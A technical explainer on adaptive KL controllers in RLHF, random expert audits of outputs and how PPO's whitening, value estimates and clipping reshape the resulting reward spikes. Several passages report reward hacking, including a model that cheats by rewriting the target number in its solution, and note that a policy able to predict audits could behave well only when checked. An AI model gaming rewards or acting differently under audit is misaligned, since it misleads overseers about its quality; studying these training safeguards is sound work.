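# Adaptive KL coefficient controllers in RLHF and their response to reward spikes

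## What are the KL penalty and an audited reward spike?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its outputs instead of on examples to copy. People compare or grade a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then trains to score well on the predictions. Too much of this training degrades the language model, so most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The weight of that penalty is the KL coefficient, β. Some implementations fix β in advance, while others use an adaptive controller, which raises β when the drift exceeds a target and lowers it when the drift falls short.

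Most rewards in a batch are close together. A reward spike is a rare positive or negative reward many times larger in magnitude than the rest. Spikes can arise by design when an expert checks a few randomly chosen outputs and each one represents many unchecked outputs. These few rewards are the most trustworthy in the run, but also the most disruptive.

### The policy and its training loop

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y given a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

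The classic training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs in rounds. In each round, the training program samples a batch of prompts, uses the policy to generate an output for each, and scores the outputs. It then computes each output's advantage, which is roughly its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. It adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far one round should move the probabilities. The next round starts with new outputs from the updated policy.

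Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this loop to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained on two million prompt-output pairs, in batches of 1,024 for writing-style tasks and 512 for summarisation, and went over each batch four times. A style task therefore took about 1,950 rounds. They also introduced the adaptive controller.

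### Measuring the drift

The reference policy, ρ, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from it. For each output that the policy writes, take the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, then average:

KL(π, ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)], with y sampled from π

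KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A single output can contribute a negative term, as B does here, but the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies assign the same probabilities.

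Swapping the two policies changes the result to 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the direction that RLHF penalties use the reverse KL. It heavily penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference has little.

Computing the KL exactly would require summing over every possible output, which is infeasible, so training programs estimate it by averaging the log-ratio over the outputs in the current batch. An adaptive controller relies only on this estimate, called the KL reading. One experiment by Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. At 8 nats, the policy makes its own typical output about 3,000 times as probable as the reference does.

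### The penalised reward and its optimum

Training then maximises the penalised reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

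This objective has an exact solution, provided the rewards have an upper bound:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the formula gives log ρ = log π* + log Z − r/β. Substituting this into the expected penalised reward of any policy π gives β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximises the expected penalised reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to recast the training as matching a target distribution, and traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

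If A gets a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 in the earlier example of two outputs at 0.5 each, the optimal policy with β = 10 picks A 52.5% of the time, barely more than the reference does. With β = 1 it picks A 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats, and with β = 0.1 it picks A 99.995% of the time. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference whatever the rewards are, while a small β lets the rewards determine the policy almost entirely.

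A pass-or-fail reward can give many outputs the same top score. Dymetman shows that, with such a reward, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs as β shrinks towards zero, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Real networks usually can't represent that target exactly, and he argues that a shrinking β then makes them concentrate on a few passing outputs.

The solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) therefore states that multiplying all rewards by c at a fixed β is the same as dividing β by c. Whether a given β is large or small depends on the size of the rewards.

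### Why anyone would audit

The r in these formulas is nearly always a proxy reward, an inexpensive automatic score that every output receives. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the proxy reward keeps rising during training while true quality falls, especially when the reward model had little preference data to learn from. Inexpensive human labels can be unreliable too. When picking the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

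Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, using the proxy more cleverly can't fix this without an expert. They study training on an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The complete record of such a training run has the same distribution whether or not the accepted answers include wrong ones, so no monitor can tell the two cases apart from the record. Nor can any adjustment based on that record guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. They extend the point to regularization, which includes the KL penalty, because it too uses only the policy and the check. An audit can overcome this limit because it adds information about correctness that the check did not supply.

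### The audited reward

Random auditing works like this. Every output gets its proxy reward. For each output the training program also flips a biased coin, and with probability p it sends the output to an expert. Let A be 1 if the expert checked the output and 0 otherwise. The training reward is:

r_train = r_proxy + (A/p)(r_expert − r_proxy)

The correction is r_expert − r_proxy, and dividing it by p compensates for applying it only to audited outputs. Since A is 1 with probability p, the average of A/p is 1, and the average of r_train for a given output is r_proxy + (r_expert − r_proxy) = r_expert. In expectation, the policy trains on the expert's score for every output, including those no expert reads. This requires that p is known and above zero, and that the coin is independent of what the correction would be. Otherwise, a policy that could predict the coin could behave well only on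 audited outputs.

The price is variance. A/p has variance (1 − p)/p, so the training reward has variance

(1 − p)/p × (r_expert − r_proxy)²

The proxy reward drops out of the average, but it reduces the variance. Suppose the expert's score is 1, the proxy reward is 0.9 and p is 0.01. Using (A/p) × r_expert alone gives a variance of 99, while keeping the proxy gives 0.99. Good proxies produce small spikes, and the large ones come from outputs whose proxy reward is far from the expert's score.

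For such an output, still with p = 0.01, the proxy reward is 1, the expert would give 0, and the gap is 1. If the coin flip doesn't select the output for checking, its training reward is 1. If the expert checks it, the correction term has size 100 and the training reward is 1 − 100 = −99. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, and on that scale the spike is 100 standard deviations.

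A batch of 256 outputs has 2.6 audits on average, and about 7.6% of batches (0.99 to the power 256) have none. If, for simplicity, every output has this same flaw, a full review would lower the batch's average reward by 1. The random audit also lowers it by 1 on average, but hardly ever by exactly that amount in a given batch. The reduction is 0 when no output is checked, 0.39 when one is, and 1.95 when five are.

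Flaws are usually rarer than that. If one output in twenty has the flaw, a batch of 256 contains about 13 flawed outputs, and there is a 12% chance that the expert checks at least one of them. In the other 88% of batches, all the flawed outputs receive the full proxy reward. The policy therefore gets a small push towards the flaw in most batches and a very large push away from it about once every eight batches.

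The calculation so far treats the expert's score as fixed. If the score varies from one reading to the next with variance s², the weighting amplifies that variation too and adds s²/p to the variance. At p = 0.01, a standard deviation of half a point adds 25. These figures are calculated assuming independent coin flips and have not been measured in a training run.

### Where random auditing comes from

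The factor 1/p comes from survey sampling, and weighting by it is called inverse-probability or inverse-propensity weighting. If a surveyor visits each household with a probability of one in a hundred, each visited household counts as a hundred. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) cites a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson for the technique.

The idea of overseeing an AI system through occasional random review also comes from blog posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes an autonomous system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback, with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, a human reviews the case, possibly long afterwards. Either way, the system acts on a prediction of what the human would have concluded. Christiano saw reasons not to cut the probability to zero, since the humans would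 get out of practice and the predictor would run out of training data.

In this scheme, the human's verdict trains the predictor and never enters the reward with a weight of 1/p, which would be 100,000 when p is 0.001%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the first large demonstration of learning from sparse human judgment, also used human judgments to train a predictor. Its agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Spikes appear only when someone puts the expert's score directly into the reward. Doing so is attractive because the correction reaches the policy without passing through a model that may introduce errors.

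Researchers are now trying both routes. *CleanRM* (2026) keeps the predictor and combines plentiful noisy feedback with a few clean labels. Its corrected loss equals the clean loss in expectation if we know how often noise flips good labels to bad (μ) and bad labels to good (ν), and if μ + ν is below 1. The correction divides by 1 − μ − ν, so noisier labels inflate the loss, much as a small p inflates the result of an audit. But whoever runs random audits knows p exactly, because they choose it.

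Li and colleagues include the expert's verdict in the reward, using a stricter automatic check in place of the expert. They train with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each output with others for the same prompt. In Countdown-Code, one of their two environments, a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and it learns to cheat by rewriting the target in its own solution file. A solution that passes the less strict test earns 1.2. They set the average reward for cheating at −0.8 and audited a random 28% of the passing solutions, so a caught cheat received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. With an audit rate of p = 0.01, it would receive −198.8.

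They also prove that, when advantages are rewards minus the group's average without further rescaling, the expected gradient is the same as if every passing solution had been through the strict check. In training, the weighted audits pushed cheating below 1% of outputs, but the resulting models scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on held-out problems than models trained by spending the same audit budget on chosen groups of outputs and deducting a fixed penalty for each caught cheat. Models trained with a full audit scored within about two points of those trained with the targeted audits. This is good evidence that the randomness of a correct-on-average reward can do damage by itself, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 40 steps with an audit rate far above 1%.

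The Countdown-Code runs had no KL penalty, so a spike had no β to change. With an adaptive controller, β changes as the corrections arrive. By the scaling rule above, doubling β halves the weight of every reward in the optimal policy, including the expert's. So although the audited reward is correct in expectation, the controller could still change how much the correction affects the policy.

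## How does the adaptive controller set the KL coefficient, and which libraries contain it?

With an adaptive controller, the user chooses a KL target, T, instead of a fixed coefficient, β, and the training program adjusts β by a small percentage after every batch. The original PPO work included an earlier version that controlled a different divergence.

### The 2017 PPO rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several rounds of gradient steps on each batch of data. Without some restraint, they found, this often produced updates large enough to ruin the policy. They tried two restraints. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. The alternative subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy before the update and the policy after it. Once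 the update is over, the program measures the divergence d that it produced, compares it with a target d_target, and adjusts β:

- If d is below d_target/1.5, halve β.
- If d is above 1.5 × d_target, double β.

β stays the same while d is between those limits. With a target of 0.01, for example, the limits are 0.0067 and 0.015. Any change to β applies from the next update.

Schulman and colleagues adapted β because no single value performed well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, since conditions change as the policy learns. They chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and reported that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β hardly mattered either, because doubling or halving β soon corrects a bad one.

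"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with adaptive and fixed KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. At their best settings, clipping scored 0.82, the adaptive penalty 0.74 and the fixed penalty 0.72. Adapting the penalty coefficient β was therefore only slightly better than choosing a good fixed value, and clipping beat both. TRL and verl, two of the RLHF libraries described below, use clipping to limit the size of each update.

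This rule limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how far it drifts from the original model. It measures each change from the policy that the previous update produced, so a policy could take two thousand small steps in the same direction, all within the target, and end up producing text very unlike anything the original model would write.

### A target for drift from the reference

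Ziegler and colleagues kept the idea of adjusting β towards a target but measured the divergence from a fixed reference policy, so drift from one batch carries over into the next measurement. Their target of 8 nats, which covers all the drift since the start of training, is also much larger than the targets of 0.003 to 0.03 that Schulman and colleagues tried for the change made by one update.

They used the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. A policy that drifts further can earn more reward but produce less natural text, so if one run ends at 12 nats and another at 6, the first may have a higher reward only because it drifted more. Holding every run at the same KL removes that difference. They used the controller for some experiments and a constant β for others.

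The controller therefore began as a way to make experiments comparable. Its designers did not present it as protection against unusual rewards.

The method works because, for given rewards, the optimal policy's divergence falls as β rises. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, a target of 0.368 nats corresponds to β = 0.455, where the optimal policy picks A 90% of the time. The controller can find that β by trial and error, without any information about the rewards.

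### The rule, part by part

After each batch, the program computes a clipped relative error e and a new β:

e = clip((KL − T)/T, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β_old × (1 + K·e)

Here KL is the value measured on the batch, and clip(z, −0.2, 0.2) replaces values below −0.2 with −0.2 and values above 0.2 with 0.2. K is the gain, which Ziegler and colleagues set to 0.1.

Dividing by T turns the error into a fraction of the target. A measured KL of 9 against a target of 6 gives +0.5, as does 0.15 against a target of 0.1. The same rule can therefore work with long or short outputs.

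Clipping the error limits the change in β from any single reading to 2% in either direction. Without the clip, increases could be much larger than decreases, because a true divergence can't be negative, so the relative error can't go below −1 but has no upper limit. A reading of ten times the target would raise β by 90% in one update, while a reading of zero would lower it by only 10%.

The controller multiplies β instead of adding to it, which keeps β positive and makes each change a percentage of its current value. The rule adds approximately K·e to ln β, which is why Ziegler and colleagues call it a "log-space proportional controller". Each step starts from the previous β, so β reflects the accumulated past errors as well as the latest one, which engineers call integral action.

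Some consequences follow by arithmetic. Ziegler and colleagues do not report them as findings.

The size of the error affects the update only when the KL reading is between 0.8T and 1.2T. Outside that range, β changes by a fixed 2%, and the error determines only whether it rises or falls. With T = 6, for example, KL readings of 7.2 and 60 both raise β by 2%, and readings of 4.8 and 0.5 both lower it by 2%.

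**The controller responds slowly.** Even if every batch reads at or above 1.2T, β takes ln 2 / ln 1.02 = 35 batches to double and about 116 to grow tenfold. The 2017 rule needs one update to double β and four to multiply it by 16. The slower response is probably justified because the two rules control different quantities. The 2017 rule controls one that starts from zero with each update, so the next β affects all of it. Divergence from the reference policy comes mostly from earlier batches, and the policy needs time to move back. If β doubled with every high reading during that time, it would be far too large by the time the policy reached the target.

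**β has no floor or ceiling.** The clip only limits how fast β changes. In the example with two outputs, no policy can be more than ln 2 = 0.693 nats from the reference. If the target T were set to 1, the true divergence could never reach 0.8T, so the controller would cut β by 2% per batch for as long as training lasted. After 1,950 batches, β would be about 10⁻¹⁷ of its initial value, and the penalty would be effectively zero.

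**β falls at the start of every run.** The policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so the first measured KL is zero. The controller lowers β at the maximum rate, regardless of the size of the error, until the measured KL reaches 0.8T. If that takes 50 batches, β drops to 36% of its initial value.

Neither formula includes the reward, so an audited reward of −99 can change β only by changing the policy enough to alter the KL measured in a later batch.

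### Five batches

The readings in this example are invented. The target is 6 nats, β starts at 0.2 and K is 0.1.

| Batch | KL reading | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.990 | 0.1980 |
| 2 | 6.3 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.005 | 0.1990 |
| 3 | 7.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | 1.020 | 0.2030 |
| 4 | 60 | +9.00 | +0.20 | 1.020 | 0.2070 |
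| 5 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.980 | 0.2029 |

The five readings average 16.4 nats, nearly three times the target, yet β ends only 1.4% above its initial value. Batch 4 has the same effect on β as batch 3, although its reading is eight times as high, and batch 5 cancels almost all of that effect. This would be the right behaviour if batch 4 were a measurement error, but if the policy really had moved 60 nats away, the controller would need many more high readings before the penalty grew much.

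### The horizon setting

Most libraries don't ask for K directly. In verl, a reinforcement learning library from ByteDance, the controller multiplies β by

1 + e × n_steps / horizon

where e is the same clipped error. When n_steps is the number of outputs in the batch, K equals the batch size divided by the horizon. To reproduce K = 0.1 with the batch sizes that Ziegler and colleagues used, the horizon would have to be 10,240 for style tasks and 5,120 for summarisation. The usual library value is 10,000.

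The advantage of this form is that the speed of β depends on the number of outputs (episodes, in reinforcement learning terms) and hardly at all on how the program divides them into batches. Let B be the batch size and H the horizon. The largest possible increase multiplies β by 1 + 0.2B/H, so the number of batches needed to double it is

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.2B/H)

Since ln(1 + z) is always less than z for positive z, n is greater than ln 2 × H/(0.2B). Multiplying by B gives the number of episodes:

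nB > 5H ln 2 ≈ 3.47H

For a horizon of 10,000, that is 34,657 episodes. B has disappeared from the bound, and the exact figures stay close to it:

| Batch size | K at horizon 10,000 | Largest increase per batch | Batches to double β | Episodes to double β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0128 | 0.26% | 271 | 34,700 |
| 256 | 0.0256 | 0.51% | 136 | 34,700 |
| 1,024 | 0.1024 | 2.05% | 34 | 35,000 |

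These are minimum times, since they assume every reading is at least 20% above the target. An expert who audits 1% of outputs would check about 347 in 34,700 episodes. With a batch size of 128, the five readings in the trace above would move β from 0.2000 to 0.2004.

RL4LMs, a research library for training language models with reinforcement learning, adjusts β without a horizon parameter. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* and wrote that it adapts β following the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Its published code fixes the gain at 0.1, so β can double in 35 batches, whatever the batch size. With batches of 128, that is about 4,500 episodes, nearly eight times faster than the horizon-based controller allows with a horizon of 10,000. Two libraries based on the same 2019 paper and using the same target can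 therefore adjust β at very different speeds.

The same file includes a short test of the controller, with a target of 0.1 and a first KL estimate of −0.2. An estimate from one batch can be negative, although the true divergence is never below zero. The relative error here is −3, which the clip limits to −0.2, so β falls by the usual 2%.

### Where the controller stands in 2026

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, enabled the controller by default from early on, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 256. Version 0.11.4 still enabled it with the same first three settings, but with a batch size of 128, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. Halving the batch size also halved K, from 0.0256 to 0.0128. This made each step smaller but did not change the number of episodes needed to double β.

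In that version, `target` sets the controller's target KL and defaults to 6. A separate setting, `target_kl`, defaults to 1 and belongs to an optional feature that stops the PPO updates early if the KL exceeds `target_kl` by more than 50%. In verl, however, `target_kl` is the controller's target.

TRL no longer has the controller. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces it to version 0.11.4 and notes that the library's modern rewrite removed it. The current version, 1.9, keeps PPO in an experimental part of the library. Its PPO trainer has a fixed `kl_coef` of 0.05 and no setting for a target or a horizon. The trainer still logs the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, so users can monitor drift and change β for the next run.

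verl has both a fixed and an adaptive controller. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, the default type is fixed, with a horizon of 10,000 and a target of 0.1 ready for anyone who selects the adaptive type. Selecting it isn't enough, though, because the controller governs only a KL penalty inside the reward, and `use_kl_in_reward` is off by default. The documentation is inconsistent about the initial β, with 0.005 in the sample configuration and 0.001 in the explanation below it.

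verl can also put the KL penalty directly into the training loss, a setting it recommends for GRPO. That penalty has its own coefficient, 0.001 by default, and the controller's settings do not apply to it. Someone who sets the controller to adaptive and then trains with the penalty in the loss would have a constant β after all.

Other libraries include the controller but don't turn it on by default. Trinity-RFT has an adaptive option in its KL functions, which is off by default according to AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, with a β of 0.001 and no preset target or horizon. The module lists verl and OpenRLHF, another RLHF library, as references. LightRFT has a fixed controller and an adaptive one with the same horizon formula as verl, and the adaptive class in OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* has no default values. TorchRL, the PyTorch project's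 reinforcement learning library, also has both fixed and adaptive controllers. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* requires users to supply an initial β, a target and a horizon.

| Library | Adaptive controller | Default β | Default target | Default horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's TRL 0.11.4 | on | 0.2 (initial) | 6 | 10,000 |
| Hugging Face's TRL 1.9 | none | 0.05 (fixed) | none | none |
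| verl | available, off | 0.005 or 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| AgentScope's Trinity-RFT | available, off | 0.001 | none | none |
| OpenDILab's LightRFT | available | set by user | set by user | set by user |
| PyTorch's TorchRL 0.8 | available | set by user | set by user | set by user |
| RL4LMs | on if the user sets a target | set by user | none | no such setting (K = 0.1) |

Lambert describes a general return to a small fixed β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models. His example of a fixed β is the 0.05 that the training library open-instruct applies directly in the loss. With the default settings of TRL 1.9 or verl, no reward spike can change β. The controller matters for runs on older versions of TRL and for runs where someone has switched it on.

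Settings don't always carry over between libraries, so it is worth checking what each one means by a KL reading and by a step. For example, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it over each output, and it counts the padding after a short output as zeros. With TorchRL's default maximum of 50 new tokens, a target of 6 copied from TRL would allow a drift of 300 nats per output. The reading would almost certainly stay below 0.8T, so β would keep falling. For outputs that use all 50 tokens, the equivalent target would be 0.12. verl's default of 0.1 also looks like a per-token figure, since 0.1 nats for a whole answer would hardly let the policy change.

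TorchRL also measures the horizon differently. It stores one average KL value per batch of generated outputs, and n_steps is the number of stored values, not the number of outputs. If the program updates the controller after every batch, n_steps is 1. At a horizon of 10,000, β then needs at least 34,657 batches to double, which is more than 4.4 million episodes with batches of 128. To match the speed TRL had at that batch size, the user would have to set the horizon to about 78. Version 0.9 of TorchRL still contains the same formula.

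## What does training do to a reward spike before the policy moves?

An adaptive controller's only input is the KL reading, so it can react to a spike only after the spike has changed the policy. Before the expert's score changes the policy, a PPO program rescales the reward, spreads it over tokens and limits its effect. In the example below, a batch of 256 outputs has rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, until an expert finds a serious flaw in one output and gives it a reward of −100. Figures without a named source are calculated from this idealised batch, not measured in a training run.

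Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents the original code of Ziegler and colleagues. The table compares that code with the current PPO trainer in TRL 1.9, also from Hugging Face, and lists the steps in the order a spike goes through them.

| Step | Original code | TRL 1.9 default |
|---|---|---|
| Clip on the score | none documented | no setting |
| Reward whitening | on | off |
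| Subtraction of the value estimate | on | on |
| Advantage whitening | on | on |
| Ratio clip | on, at 20% | on, at 20% |
| Gradient-norm clip | none documented | on, at 1.0 |

TRL has no option to turn advantage whitening on or off. Its trainer follows the implementation described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which whitens advantages and was built to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results.

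### Clipping and rescaling the score

Before any other step, the older TRL trainer from Hugging Face, which has the adaptive controller, can divide the scores by their running standard deviation, with or without subtracting the running mean. It can then clip the result to a fixed range.

Clipping scores removes most of the correction that audits provide. In the earlier audit example, a flawed output gets 1 if the expert doesn't check it and −99 if the expert does, which averages to 0 at an audit rate of 1%. If the program clips scores at ±10, the average becomes 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so the flawed output still gets 89% of the reward that auditing should have cancelled.

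Dividing by a running standard deviation is gentler, because it is computed over many batches and one spike hardly changes it. If one output in twenty has the flaw, spikes of this size raise the long-run standard deviation from 1 to about 2.4. Every score, audited or not, then shrinks by the same factor, so the correction stays in proportion to the proxy rewards. But the trainer subtracts the KL penalty after this step, so β has about 2.4 times as much weight relative to the rewards.

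### Whitening a batch that contains a spike

Whitening divides by the standard deviation of the current batch, usually after subtracting the mean. The original code whitens the rewards first, adding the mean back afterwards, and later whitens the advantages. It works on tokens, but the effect is easier to see with one number per output. For N outputs with an ordinary standard deviation of σ and one spike of size S, the whitened spike is

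z = √(N − 1) × S / √(S² + Nσ²)

| Spike | Standard deviation of the batch | Whitened spike | An ordinary difference of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 16.0 | 0.016 |

The whitened spike can never exceed √255, or about 15.97. Above a size of roughly 16, a larger spike mainly increases the standard deviation that the program then divides by. Whitening preserves the sign of the expert's correction and which output it applies to, but removes almost all information about its size. A correction ten times as large produces a whitened value about 1% larger.

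Whitening divides every reward in a batch by the same number, so the spike is still 100 times an ordinary reward in that batch. But whitening shrinks the rare large loss for a flaw without shrinking the small undeserved gains in other batches, so the two no longer balance. With the same flaw as before, the average reward is now 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−15.8) = 0.83 instead of 0, assuming no other spike in the batch. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the spike would be −999 before whitening and the average reward would be 0.98 after it. Dividing the correction by the audit rate makes up for the rarity of audits, but whitening undoes most of that. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover advantages rescaled in this way.

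Whitening is much less of a concern with ordinary rewards, because their standard deviation is nearly the same in every batch and dividing by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. It can still have side effects, though. Huang and colleagues trained summarisers with and without reward whitening, with no audits involved, and found that whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their preference rate.

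The ceiling also depends on how many outputs are normalised together. The original code whitens each minibatch separately, so splitting the 256 outputs into four minibatches would lower the ceiling to √63, about 7.9. By default, the GRPO code in verl standardises rewards among the outputs for a single prompt. With eight outputs per prompt, a spike's standardised reward can't exceed 2.5 in magnitude. After a large negative spike, the other seven outputs each get about +0.35, almost regardless of quality, but the rewards for other prompts are unaffected.

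### The value estimate and the spread over tokens

PPO next subtracts the value model's prediction of the final reward, which is based on the text so far. Huang and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so near the end of an output its prediction is close to the proxy reward. It can't predict the audit, which depends on a random coin flip. If the prediction is 1 and the audited reward is −99, the difference is −100, so the subtraction doesn't reduce the spike.

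The value model also trains on the spike, using a squared-error loss, so an error of 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as an error of 1. If the model learned to predict very low rewards for similar text, unaudited outputs in later batches would receive rewards above its predictions, and training would push the policy back towards the flaw. Clipping the value update limits this effect. In TRL, once a token's value prediction has moved 0.2 towards its target, that token's loss stops pushing it further.

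Reward whitening also changes the scale of the rewards just before the value model's predictions are subtracted. Counting whole outputs again, suppose an ordinary output earns 1 where the value model predicted 0.8, for an advantage of +0.2. In the batch with the spike of −100, whitening turns the ordinary output's reward into −0.17 and its advantage into −0.97. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) argues that an arbitrary value function does not bias the policy gradient. If so, this change would add noise rather than a systematic push, but it would do so in a batch where the ordinary signals are already faint.

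The reward sits on the last token, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) carries it back to the earlier ones. At each token t the program computes the surprise, δ, which is the token's reward plus the change in the value estimate:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A token's advantage is δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, summed to the end of the output. TRL sets λ to 0.95, so the spike shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end. The first token receives 31% of the spike in a 24-token output, 7% at TRL's default length of 53 tokens, and almost none in a thousand-token answer.

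Yuan and colleagues attributed PPO's failure on long chains of reasoning to this decay and a badly initialised value model. When they pretrained the value model and used λ = 1 for its targets, while keeping a smaller λ for the policy, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0. In an audit, the decay means that a spike can affect the wrong words. If a long answer goes wrong in its first paragraph, most of the expert's correction falls on the last few dozen tokens, even if those tokens are fine.

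### Whitening over tokens

The ceiling of 16 needs adjusting because the programs whiten over tokens rather than whole outputs. A batch of 256 outputs with 24 tokens each has 6,144 values. If we ignore the small KL penalties, so that only the last token of each output carries a reward, one spike can reach √6,143, or about 78. Advantages lie between 16 and 78 because GAE spreads the spike over several tokens.

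| What the program whitens | Spike of 100 | Spike of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One value per output | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Token advantages, 24 tokens, at the last token | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Token advantages, 53 tokens, at the last token | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Token rewards, 24 tokens, at the last token | 77.4 | 78.4 |

The advantage rows assume that all outputs have the same length and that their advantages fade at the same rate, with λ = 0.95. With λ = 1, every token in an output has the same advantage, and the figures return to 15.8 and 16.0.

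Most tokens have values near zero, so whitening enlarges the ordinary signals in a normal batch too. The higher numbers therefore do not mean that more of the correction remains. A spike of 100 still shrinks the ordinary signals by a factor of 6.3 compared with a batch without a spike, and a spike of 1,000 produces almost the same update as a spike of 100.

### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

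The original code subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward before whitening, so whitening shrinks the penalty along with everything else. Suppose β is 0.05 and a typical output has drifted by 6 nats, for a total penalty of 0.30. Whitening reduces that penalty to 0.047 in the batch with the spike of 100, and to 0.005 with a spike of 1,000. The pull towards the reference policy is therefore weakest in the batch with the largest single push away from the current policy.

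In verl's PPO runs with the adaptive controller, the KL penalty is part of the reward and the GAE code always whitens the advantages, so the effective KL coefficient in a batch with a reward spike differs from the β the controller chose. For a spike of 100, the effective coefficient is about a sixth of that β.

A penalty in the loss avoids the problem. The program adds it after computing the advantages, so whitening doesn't shrink the 0.30. Whitening still shrinks ordinary rewards, though, so for that one batch the penalty is about six times as strong relative to them as usual. The policy then learns less from the other 255 outputs and is pulled more strongly towards the reference.

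### The ratio clip

PPO clips the ratio w, which is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For an advantage Â and a clipping limit of 20%, PPO maximises the smaller of wÂ and clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × Â.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work out when this stops the gradient:

- With a positive advantage, the gradient disappears once w exceeds 1.2.
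- With a negative advantage, it disappears once w falls below 0.8.
- In every other case the full gradient passes, including when w has moved outside the range in the wrong direction.

A positive spike can therefore keep raising a token's probability until it is 20% above its starting point, and a negative spike can keep lowering it until it is 20% below. But at the first gradient step on a batch, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, however large the advantage is. TRL takes four passes over each batch with a single minibatch, which makes four gradient steps, and the clip can restrain only the last three. If the first step lowers a token's ratio from 1 to 0.4, the clip removes any further push from that token but does not restore its probability.

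Steps can overshoot like this even without spikes. When Hugging Face reproduced the original code with PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser, ratios after two passes ranged from 0.40 to 1.81, although the clip was set at 20%. With a version of Adam that copied the original TensorFlow arithmetic, the ratios stayed between 0.73 and 1.25.

The limit also applies to each token separately, so the clip still allows a large change in how often the policy writes the audited text. If all 24 tokens of an output stop exactly at 0.8, the output's probability falls by a factor of about 210, and if they all stop at 1.2, it rises by a factor of about 80.

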